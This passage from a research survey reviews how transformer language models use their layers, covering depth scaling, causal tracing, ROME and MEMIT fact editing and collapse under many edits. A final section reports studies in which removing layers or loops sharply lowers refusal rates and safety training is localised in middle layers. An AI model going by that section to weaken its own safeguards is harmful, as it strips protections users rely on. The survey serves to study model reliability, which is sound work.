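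Other researchers have found gains of different sizes. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) added only this change to an 8-layer model with 70 million parameters, and the training loss fell by 0.36%. He suggests it may matter more in deeper models. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for each method and still found a clear benefit at 1.3 billion parameters, where average accuracy on eight tests rose from 48.0% to 50.9%.

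The theory behind the remedy is weaker than the results. The abstract of *The Curse of Depth* says the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, but the proof only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. In the proof's formula, each layer multiplies the variance, σ², by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about σ. The standard deviation then rises by roughly one half per layer, so the variance grows with the square of the depth. Sun, Song and colleagues derive their strict limit on the combined effect of the late layers from the exponential case. With quadratic growth, layers still get closer to passing their input along unchanged as depth increases, but so slowly that many late layers together can have a large effect.

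It is also unclear why the scaling should help late layers. In the idealised example, shrinking layer l's contribution to 1/√l slows the growth of the stream, but it shrinks the contribution by a larger factor than the stream. After 25 layers, the next addition would turn the stream by about 6° instead of 11°. Training may reverse this, because Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned scales in such models largely undo the fixed reduction. The method could therefore work mainly by making early training smoother, and the lower perplexity does not prove that it works by restoring the late layers.

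### Sparsity and the number of useful layers

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, which shares two authors with *The Curse of Depth*. They propose that sparsity slows the growth of the stream, using "sparsity" broadly to mean that fewer parts of a model interact at once. The term covers weights close to zero, attention concentrated on a few tokens, attention heads that share some of their computations, and experts that stay idle for most tokens.

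They first trained Pre-LN models of equal width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. To test each layer, they replaced it with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. In their text, the share of useful layers falls from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer one, but in their table all 12 layers of the shallowest model are useful, and 18 of 32 in the deepest. By the table's figures, extra depth still adds useful layers, but at a declining rate, since going from 12 to 32 layers added 6 useful ones. Perplexity improved only from 13.72 to 13.47 while the model grew from 900 million to 2.3 billion parameters.

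This score measures how much a layer does beyond a linear function. A layer that performs an essential linear operation would count as useless, so the score can't replace a measurement of the damage from deleting a layer.

They then varied the training of a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. The table converts their scores into numbers of layers.

| Setting | Perplexity | Useful layers of 16 |
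|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 15.63 | 12 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 14.83 | 13 |
| Weight decay 1.0 | 15.55 | 11 |
| Training texts of 256 tokens | 18.51 | 11 |
| Training texts of 2,048 tokens | 14.51 | 13 |
| Training texts of 8,192 tokens | 16.30 | 12 |
| Separate keys and values for each attention head | 14.52 | 13 |
| Keys and values shared by 16 heads | 14.47 | 14 |

Most of these improvements amount to one or two layers crossing a threshold. Using experts had a somewhat larger effect. A mixture-of-experts model that used one billion of its 7 billion parameters per token scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary model with one billion parameters, though the mixture-of-experts model also had seven times as many parameters in total.

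As weight decay increased, the variance of the last layer's output fell steadily, but the number of useful layers rose and then fell. Longer training texts gave a similar result. Low variance is therefore not enough to make layers useful, and Muhtar and colleagues attribute the drop in useful layers to excessive damping. The results also do not fully fit the suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that weight decay limits late layers, because models trained with moderate weight decay used their depth slightly better.

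Combining the measures worked better than any of them alone. Spreading 1.2 billion parameters over 32 layers instead of 16 lowered average accuracy on two tests by half a point. With longer texts, stronger weight decay, shared keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers, the 32-layer model gained 4.6 points, and its share of useful layers rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Each of these changes can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the size of the residual stream, so the experiments show that the changes are associated with better use of depth but do not establish the mechanism.

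### Stacks of up to 512 layers

If growth of the stream is what holds late layers back, methods that limit it should do best in very deep models. Srivastava and Kanan tested this with narrow models of 48 to 512 layers and 18 to 111 million parameters. The results, in terms of loss, were as follows:

- Post-LN training failed from 192 layers upward.
- Pre-LN with 1/√l scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. So did Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward part.
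- Plain Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512.
- DeepNet, a modified form of Post-LN designed for very deep models, improved at every depth but had a higher loss than the researchers' own method.
- Their own method, LayerRoPE, had the lowest loss at every depth and improved almost without interruption up to 512 layers.

LayerRoPE shares one set of normalisation scales across all layers, stretching and rotating it by an amount that depends on each layer's position. It applies these scales to the input and output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer. Training reduced the inputs and amplified the outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the final residual stream was four times that of an ordinary Pre-LN model and 14 times that of a model with 1/√l scaling.

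The most successful method made the stream larger, which is hard to reconcile with the view that growth is the problem. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that a layer needs to adjust what it reads and writes according to its depth, and that the size of the stream matters less. The 512-layer results come from one run per method at the main learning rate, although the top methods ranked in the same order in a separate search over learning rates. The experiments measured only loss, and nobody removed layers from these models, so it is unknown whether the 400th layer of a LayerRoPE model does more than the 400th layer of a Pre-LN one.

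### Do larger models compute anything new in their late layers?

Csordás and colleagues confirmed that deeper models generally perform better in a comparison of 132 published base models, even after allowing for other measures of size. They then asked whether the additional layers perform new computations or divide the same work into smaller steps.

In one experiment, the researchers skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B for only the first part of a text and measured how the model's processing of later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers near the output. When they measured the effect on the prediction for the current token instead, the late layers mattered about as much as the others. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the prediction of the next token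 and produces little that later tokens reuse.

The architecture accounts for some of this decline. A layer's output at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and late layers have few layers above them. This would produce a gradual decline towards the output, but the change in Llama was abrupt and came near the middle.

They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, so a higher score means that later layers contribute more. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

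Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear function to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up in both. If the larger model had done the same work in its first 28 layers and something new in the other 20, those last 20 would have had no good match in the smaller model. The larger model therefore looks like a stretched version of the smaller one. But the linear functions did not predict its residual stream perfectly, and the part they missed could include new computation.

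Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work in December 2025 to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model switches from building up features to refining its prediction, and locate it in three ways:

1. the layer at which contributions stop opposing the existing stream, on average, and start reinforcing it;
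2. the layer at which the logit lens prediction has covered half the distance to the final one, measured by KL divergence;
3. the first layer at which the five most probable tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

By the first measure, on HellaSwag, the switch came after 61% of the layers in the two smallest base models, 58% in the 14-billion-parameter model and 69% in the largest. Larger models had more layers on both sides of the switch, in roughly the same proportion. Models that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning did not switch later than the models they came from. The switch also did not move consistently later from HellaSwag to school mathematics to a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers infer that reasoning models improve by writing more steps, not by computing more deeply for each token. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues'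 finding that further training did not move a model's critical layers for mathematics.

The exact figures are not very reliable. In the largest base model, on HellaSwag, the switch came at 69%, 95% or 97% of the depth, depending on the measure, so the refining stage could include almost a third of the model or only its last two or three layers. In one small reasoning model, the second measure gave 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures in particular are somewhat unstable.

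Refining a prediction is also useful, which may be one reason why removing late layers harms written answers more than multiple-choice scores.

### Is Pre-LN the root cause?

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, provide evidence that Pre-LN does not fully explain why late layers are ineffective. Li and colleagues call Pre-LN "the root cause", and *The Curse of Depth* repeats the claim. If Pre-LN were the whole explanation, a Pre-LN model should underuse its late layers however it was trained, and limiting the growth of the residual stream should correct the problem. The 2025 results are evidence against both predictions.

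The researchers trained Pre-LN models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, some in the usual way and some by gradual growth. A grown model starts with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers copy four layers from the middle and insert the copies there, until the 1.7-billion-parameter model has 24 layers. They used an existing growth method, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses the layers to copy slightly differently. Growth made training about 29% faster because the model was shallow for much of the time.

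The grown models relied more on their late layers. The researchers trained a small translator at each depth to turn the residual stream into a prediction, and tested these translators on a simple task of tracking variables in arithmetic. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. On math word problems, the ordinary model scored 13.8%, MIDAS 16.1% and LIDAS 18.6%, although all three predicted ordinary text about equally well.

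Pre-LN is therefore compatible with useful late layers. The late layers of a grown model may be useful because new layers are added in the middle, so the last layers start as the top of a much shallower network that cannot work without them. Kapl and colleagues themselves emphasise that growth leads the model to repeat similar blocks of computation through the middle of the stack.

Kapl and colleagues also trained models with 1/√l scaling. These used their late layers less than the ordinary models did, by all three measures, and reached their best accuracy on the variable-tracking task earlier. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scaling did not improve the prediction of ordinary text either. The lower use of late layers conflicts with the deletion results in *The Curse of Depth*, which came from a 130-million-parameter model trained on 2.2 billion tokens. Kapl and colleagues trained their larger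 model on 400 billion tokens, and an early advantage may disappear over such a long run.

The matched pair of small models shows that normalisation can shift importance from one end of the stack to the other, so Pre-LN is a contributing cause, though its effect depends on the rest of the training. The training task may also matter. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on mathematics questions and answers. Some learned to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. The answer-only models used more of their layers when answering, perhaps because they used no capacity to predict the question text, which is largely unpredictable. The researchers examined only four problems in this way, so the result needs testing in larger experiments.

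## Locating and editing facts in particular layers

The experiments so far show which layers a model depends on, but not where it stores facts. To study storage, researchers look for the layers where a model retrieves a single fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and then try to change the weights there so that the model answers Paris instead. These two tests often point to different layers, though a layer that passed both would seem a good candidate for where the model stores the fact.

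### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right next word is "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer.
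2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

They repeat the third run for every combination of token and layer. The effect of a restored vector is

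p(Seattle, restored) − p(Seattle, corrupted)

In a similar example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" in GPT-J from 0.923 to 0.001. A vector that raised the probability to 0.4 would have an effect of 0.399.

Meng, Bau and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring only the feed-forward output recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention output recovered at most 1.6.

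A restored vector contains everything the layers below it have added, so a strong effect at layer 15 shows that the information is present by then but not which layer supplied it. To narrow this down, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while keeping the feed-forward parts above it, at the same token, in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept theirs. So the model needs the feed-forward parts in between to process the subject's name. The researchers propose that these parts add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

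### A ROME edit

To test this account, they developed ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which changes the second matrix of one feed-forward part. They treat this matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key, k, is the input that reaches W at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different openings. The value, v, is a new output for that key. The researchers find it by gradient descent, looking for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" without much changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". They then set

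W′ = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited layer now produces the new value whenever it meets that key.

The formula also shows how an edit can change the output for other subjects. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix, and that another landmark's key has the same length as k and a cosine of 0.1 with it. The edit then shifts the output for that landmark by 10% of the change made for the Space Needle. A key at right angles to k gives the same output as before.

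Meng and colleagues score edits on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is how often the true answer is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other buildings in Seattle. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. They also check whether the model has begun to repeat itself.

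| Model and edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, one ROME edit at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 ROME edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

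"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL and found that edits generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the peak in its causal tracing results. The paper took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts.

### MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers

The last two rows of the table come from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduces MEMIT, a method for writing many facts at once. Tracing in GPT-J pointed to the feed-forward parts of layers 3 to 8 out of 28, and MEMIT edits all six. For each new fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter of the rest, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Because each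 layer changes the input of the next, MEMIT recalculates the keys after every step.

ROME worked well for up to ten successive edits to GPT-J but was getting worse by 32. After 10,000, all three of its scores were close to 50%, as they would be for a model with random preferences. The MEMIT model's specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7, but its text remained about as varied as before.

### How little tracing says about where to edit

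Hase and colleagues found that many facts in GPT-J had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, counted from 1. Edits to the usual layers could change those facts anyway. To see whether tracing could predict the best layer for each fact, they edited 652 facts separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

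(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits under this numbering, the correlation between an edit's score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of that variance probably comes from the last layer's failure. Edits fail there because they act at the subject's position, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry the change to the position where the model gives its answer.

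Nearly every edit succeeded, which also left little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other scores, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also changed the task, for instance by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. In these variants the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in the variant with noise, which is the most similar to tracing.

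Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer can override what several others contribute, even if the fact was stored elsewhere. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. If the explanation is right, a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored, because edits to other layers would have succeeded too.

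In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached the same conclusion for model behaviour more generally. They adapted alignment training to find the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model.

### What tracing can still do

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing can show which layer to edit for each fact. Even if it can't, it can still indicate a useful region on average, which is how Meng and colleagues used it.

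Part of the problem may be that traces of single facts are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but a measure that can move by eight layers with rewording is unlikely to predict the best layer for editing a fact. Further training can also shift the average trace. In *Moir* (2026), its peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

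Average tracing results sometimes match editing results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

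Facts of the form "X is in Y" are also the simplest kind of knowledge to locate and edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced different forms of the same rule, such as its formula and its description in words, to different ranges of layers. Its method therefore edits two groups of layers for each rule.

### Choosing a layer in newer models

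Since tracing is unreliable, some researchers test every layer. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama 3 8B. Layer 1, the second from the input, gave the best results overall. Edits made there with ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 98.1% for generalisation and 85.7% for specificity. Layer 1 was also best in Llama 2 7B, for which earlier work had recommended layer 5.

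This result shows that a sensitive layer can still be suitable for editing. The feed-forward part of layer 1 is one of the three parts whose removal most harms Llama 3 8B, and in Llama 2 7B the matrix that ROME edits in layer 1 contains the super weight. Yet a small change in the right direction to such a layer can alter one fact and leave most others intact.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) also used tests to choose layers 4 and 5 in Mistral 7B and 2 to 4 in GPT-J. But many researchers still copy earlier settings. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), for example, edits layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) lists the same range for Llama 2 7B.

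Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing the best single layer for a whole dataset with editing the best layer for each fact. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, on five datasets. The single layer usually did nearly as well. In GPT-2 XL, it produced 99.9% of the new answers on the question-answering dataset zsRE, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, where the figures were 82.6% and 89.0%.

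They call such layers "golden" and conclude that their location depends on the model but hardly on the data. Their own results suggest this is too simple, because the best layer also depends on the score used. The table gives the best layer on zsRE for each score, with layers numbered from 0. Reasoning here means answering a question that follows from the new fact.

| Model | Number of layers | New answer | Rephrased question | Unrelated facts | Reasoning | Overall |
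|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 | 19 |

The best layer for preserving unrelated facts in GPT-2 XL was the last one, probably because an edit there barely affects the answer. The best overall layer varied between datasets, from 3 to 16 in Llama 2 7B and from 11 to 41 in Gemma 3 12B. Many layers seem about equally good, so small differences decide which one ranks first. In Llama 2 7B, edits to randomly chosen layers produced 95.8% of the new answers on zsRE, compared with 96.3% for layers chosen by the researchers' method. The choice mattered more in GPT-2 XL, where the figures were 85.4% and 98.5%.

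Datta and colleagues' method needs no trial edits. It calculates the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer, and favours the layer where their dot product is largest. On GPT-2 XL, its overall scores were about 2% higher on average than those from tracing. They also found that tracing did better than random choice, so it still gives some weak guidance on which layer to edit.

### Many edits to the same model

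Keeping a model up to date would require repeated edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that, as edits accumulate, the model slowly loses earlier edits and unrelated facts, and then a single edit can ruin it. MEMIT was more robust than ROME, which forgot almost three times as many of the edited facts, but MEMIT also did steadily more harm to neighbouring facts. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-2 XL and GPT-J each lost every edited and unrelated fact in the test after 25 edits with ROME, while GPT-J lost none in the same test with MEMIT.

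Part of the damage comes from the growth of the edited matrices. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), up to 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B increased the size of the edited matrices more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled it with AlphaEdit, a later method. The matrices in other layers did not change. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found similar growth in GPT-2 XL, although the activations became smaller on average. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that, in the worst case, an edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but its size stays bounded if each update gives the same result as editing all the facts together.

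Two papers from 2026 give different accounts of how this growth harms the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, blame damage to the strongest patterns in the weight matrices. Protecting those patterns preserved much more of the model's general ability, even over 20,000 edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look instead at directions in which a layer's output normally varies very little. If σ is the strength of a direction over n sample inputs, and an edit shifts the output by c along it, the relative change is

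√n × |c| / σ

so a small shift along a weak direction is large compared with what the model normally produces there. It does not follow that the shift matters, since a direction with almost no variation may carry almost no information, and the researchers do not assume that these directions are meaningful.

Neither account singles out early or late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ren and colleagues found extremely weak directions in all seven layers they measured, from layer 5 to layer 31, with no steady trend.

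Few studies vary the depth of the edits and hold everything else constant. *LSTMem* (2026) did so in Qwen3.5 2B, writing facts from zsRE into the first, middle or last eight of its 24 layers. Deeper edits made the model better at recalling the new facts but interfered much more with existing ones. The combined scores were 62.7 for the first eight layers, 69.0 for the middle eight and 66.0 for the last eight. Early edits should have interfered most if damage depended mainly on how many layers a change passes through, but the deeper edits may simply have been stronger, since they also installed the new facts better.

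Moving the edits to different layers does not always prevent collapse. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited a DeepSeek model at the layers identified by tracing, the layers usually edited in Llama 2, and those usually edited in GPT-2 XL. All three choices did badly after 10,000 edits. With the traced layers, the success rate fell from 20.17% after 1,000 edits to 0.4% after 10,000.

The damage from MEMIT is also hard to assign to one of the layers it edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applied the saved changes to one layer alone, and then to all the layers except one. In both cases the harm was much smaller than with the full edit. The paper concludes that no single layer is sufficient or necessary for the damage. The claim that none is necessary is doubtful, because leaving out any one layer reduced the harm, which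 suggests that the layers cause it together. General ability also varied greatly between runs. MMLU accuracy was 62.8% before editing and had hardly changed after 100 AlphaEdit edits in any of three runs, but after 1,000 edits it was 51.8% in one, 27.5% in another and 24.5% in the third.

Collapse can be avoided, however. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several recent methods share a normalisation step that lets early edits make later ones easier. But Ren and colleagues report consistent damage to a model's core abilities from methods that change its weights, and found that looking up the new facts in an outside store worked better in every condition they tested.

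Some edits also appear to override the old fact without erasing it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found prompts that made edited models return to their original answers, and linked this to certain attention heads in later layers.

### What removing a layer says about storage

Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers may store knowledge. The results of removing layers cannot establish this, but tracing gives it some support, since the average recall sites in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J lie in the first 40% of the layers.

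A model may need a layer to process a question even if that layer doesn't store the answer. In key-value retrieval, for example, the answer is in the prompt, but the model still needs its early layers. Removing an early layer could likewise damage factual recall by leaving later layers unable to identify the subject. In Lad and colleagues' four-stage account, a model joins the pieces of a name in one of its first steps.

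A layer may hold facts even if the model still answers correctly without it. MEMIT, for example, spreads each new fact over several layers, so the model might still recall the fact after losing one of them. Facts learned in ordinary training may be spread out too, which would explain why Nepal and colleagues found no layer as critical to factual recall as some layers are to mathematics.

Claims that a layer "stores" a fact thus often run together three different questions.

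| Question | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At what depth can someone read the fact? | a probe on the residual stream | whether the model uses it, and which earlier layer supplied it |
| Which layers does the answer need? | deleting a layer | whether the layer holds the fact or only prepares or carries it |
| Where can someone change the answer? | ROME or MEMIT | whether the original fact was there |

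Causal tracing falls between the first two rows. It shows that a vector carries enough information to restore the answer and that later layers can use that information, but it doesn't show which weights the information came from.

Researchers could test Gromov and colleagues' suggestion more directly with edited facts, because they know which weights they changed. They could write a set of new facts into one middle layer, delete the other layers one at a time, and count how many facts the model still recalls. If deleting a layer makes the model lose the facts, the model needs that layer to recall them, even though the researchers wrote them into a different one.

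## Effects of layer changes on safety training and reliability

After pretraining, developers train chat models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most pruning studies test knowledge or skill rather than this behaviour. The studies that do measure it have mostly removed individual weights or used other kinds of compression, so they provide little evidence about which layers matter most.

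### Refusals after layers are removed

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They gave the intact and shortened models 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. The intact models refused 66 to 97% of the unsafe prompts, while the shortened models refused 29 to 51%.

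The safety score is the average of how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. A model that refuses nothing scores 50%, so the table also shows how much of its margin above 50% each model kept. It does the same for MMLU.

| Model | Layers removed | Safety score kept | Safety kept above 50% | MMLU kept above guessing | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 75% | 39% | −5% | 7% |
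| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 80% | 37% | 24% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 77% | 29% | 68% | 6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 85% | 64% | 9% | 2% |

Written mathematics failed before refusals did in all four models. The comparison between refusals and MMLU is less consistent. SmolLM2 lost more of its safety margin than of its knowledge margin, while Qwen lost less of its safety margin. Llama and OLMo were already close to guessing on MMLU before the cut, so their figures are not very informative.

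Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found the same order with smaller cuts. They measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Qwen3 1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its GSM8K accuracy after losing two of its 28 layers. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed a similar difference after losing one layer.

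Recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers several times in a loop, showed the reverse order. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs four loops. With one loop, it kept 40% of its GSM8K accuracy but only 16% of its refusal gap. Two other Ouro models showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically clear. Safety training with randomly chosen numbers of loops helped, much as LayerDrop prepares a model to lose layers. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B then refused 59% of harmless prompts, compared with 87% after ordinary safety training. It refused 98% of harmful prompts in both cases.

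Refusals are hard to count in badly damaged models. Dhoka and colleagues looked for 27 refusal phrases near the start of each answer, so garbled text counts as a failure to refuse. Azizi and colleagues mainly used another model as a judge. When they kept only a quarter of Qwen3 1.7B's layers, it solved no mathematics problems, yet its measured refusal rates were 95% on harmful prompts and 99% on harmless ones. They describe the model as neither refusing nor helping. Broken output can therefore lower the refusal rate in one study and raise it in another. Dhoka and colleagues also did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so the fall in refusals may overstate the danger.

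### How well accuracy predicts reliability

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on more than 40 datasets. These included Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, the Nvidia model with half its layers removed, and its sister model, which has narrower layers instead of fewer. The table shows each one's score as a percentage of the intact Llama's.

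| Measure | Half the layers removed | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 92 | 95 |
| Truthfulness | 71 | 54 |
| Safety | 86 | 84 |
| Fairness | 69 | 75 |
| Robustness to altered input | 84 | 79 |
| Privacy | 62 | 70 |
| Ethics | 82 | 86 |

Both models lost more on every measure of reliability than on knowledge, so the problem is not specific to removing layers. The comparison may overstate the effect of compression, because the public depth-pruned model lacks Nvidia's later instruction training.

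Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, only one of which removed whole layers, overall performance correlated strongly with truthfulness, robustness and ethics (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90) but hardly at all with safety (−0.04). The correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant, though 17 cases are too few to rule out a moderate link.

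An earlier evaluation, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), covered fairness, toxicity and robustness, among other aspects of trustworthiness. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), it too found that the effects of compression varied greatly from one aspect to another.

### Where alignment training makes its changes

Several studies find that alignment training, the further training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, affects refusals through the middle layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a few adjacent middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without that training to see which weights transferred refusals. The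 feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 11 had the strongest effect in both pairs of models. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied internal vectors instead of weights and found that the effects of preference training were concentrated in the middle layers, with little from early or late ones, though it tested only one pair of models.

These methods show which layers safety training changed, but refusals may also depend on layers that it barely changed. Dhoka and colleagues removed layers 12 and 13 of 16 from Llama 3.2 1B, well above the middle, and refusals still fell. The effects of different layers also do not simply add up. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals.

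*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) casts more doubt on the idea that safety behavior is confined to a small part of the model. It traced refusals mainly to middle and late layers. But in a model that had already lost half its weights, removing the 30 components that seemed most important for safety did no more harm than removing random ones. The model gave genuine refusals 32.5% of the time in one case and 32.6% in the other.

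Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, studied alignment in a broader sense. They trained models on example instructions and conversations, and judged the results by knowledge, common sense and quality of conversation, not refusals. They count every weight matrix as a separate layer, which gives 225 in Llama 2 7B. Once training has settled, they learn a score s for each matrix:

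W = W₀ + σ(s) × ΔW

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the change from training, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. A matrix is important if keeping its change lowers the loss.

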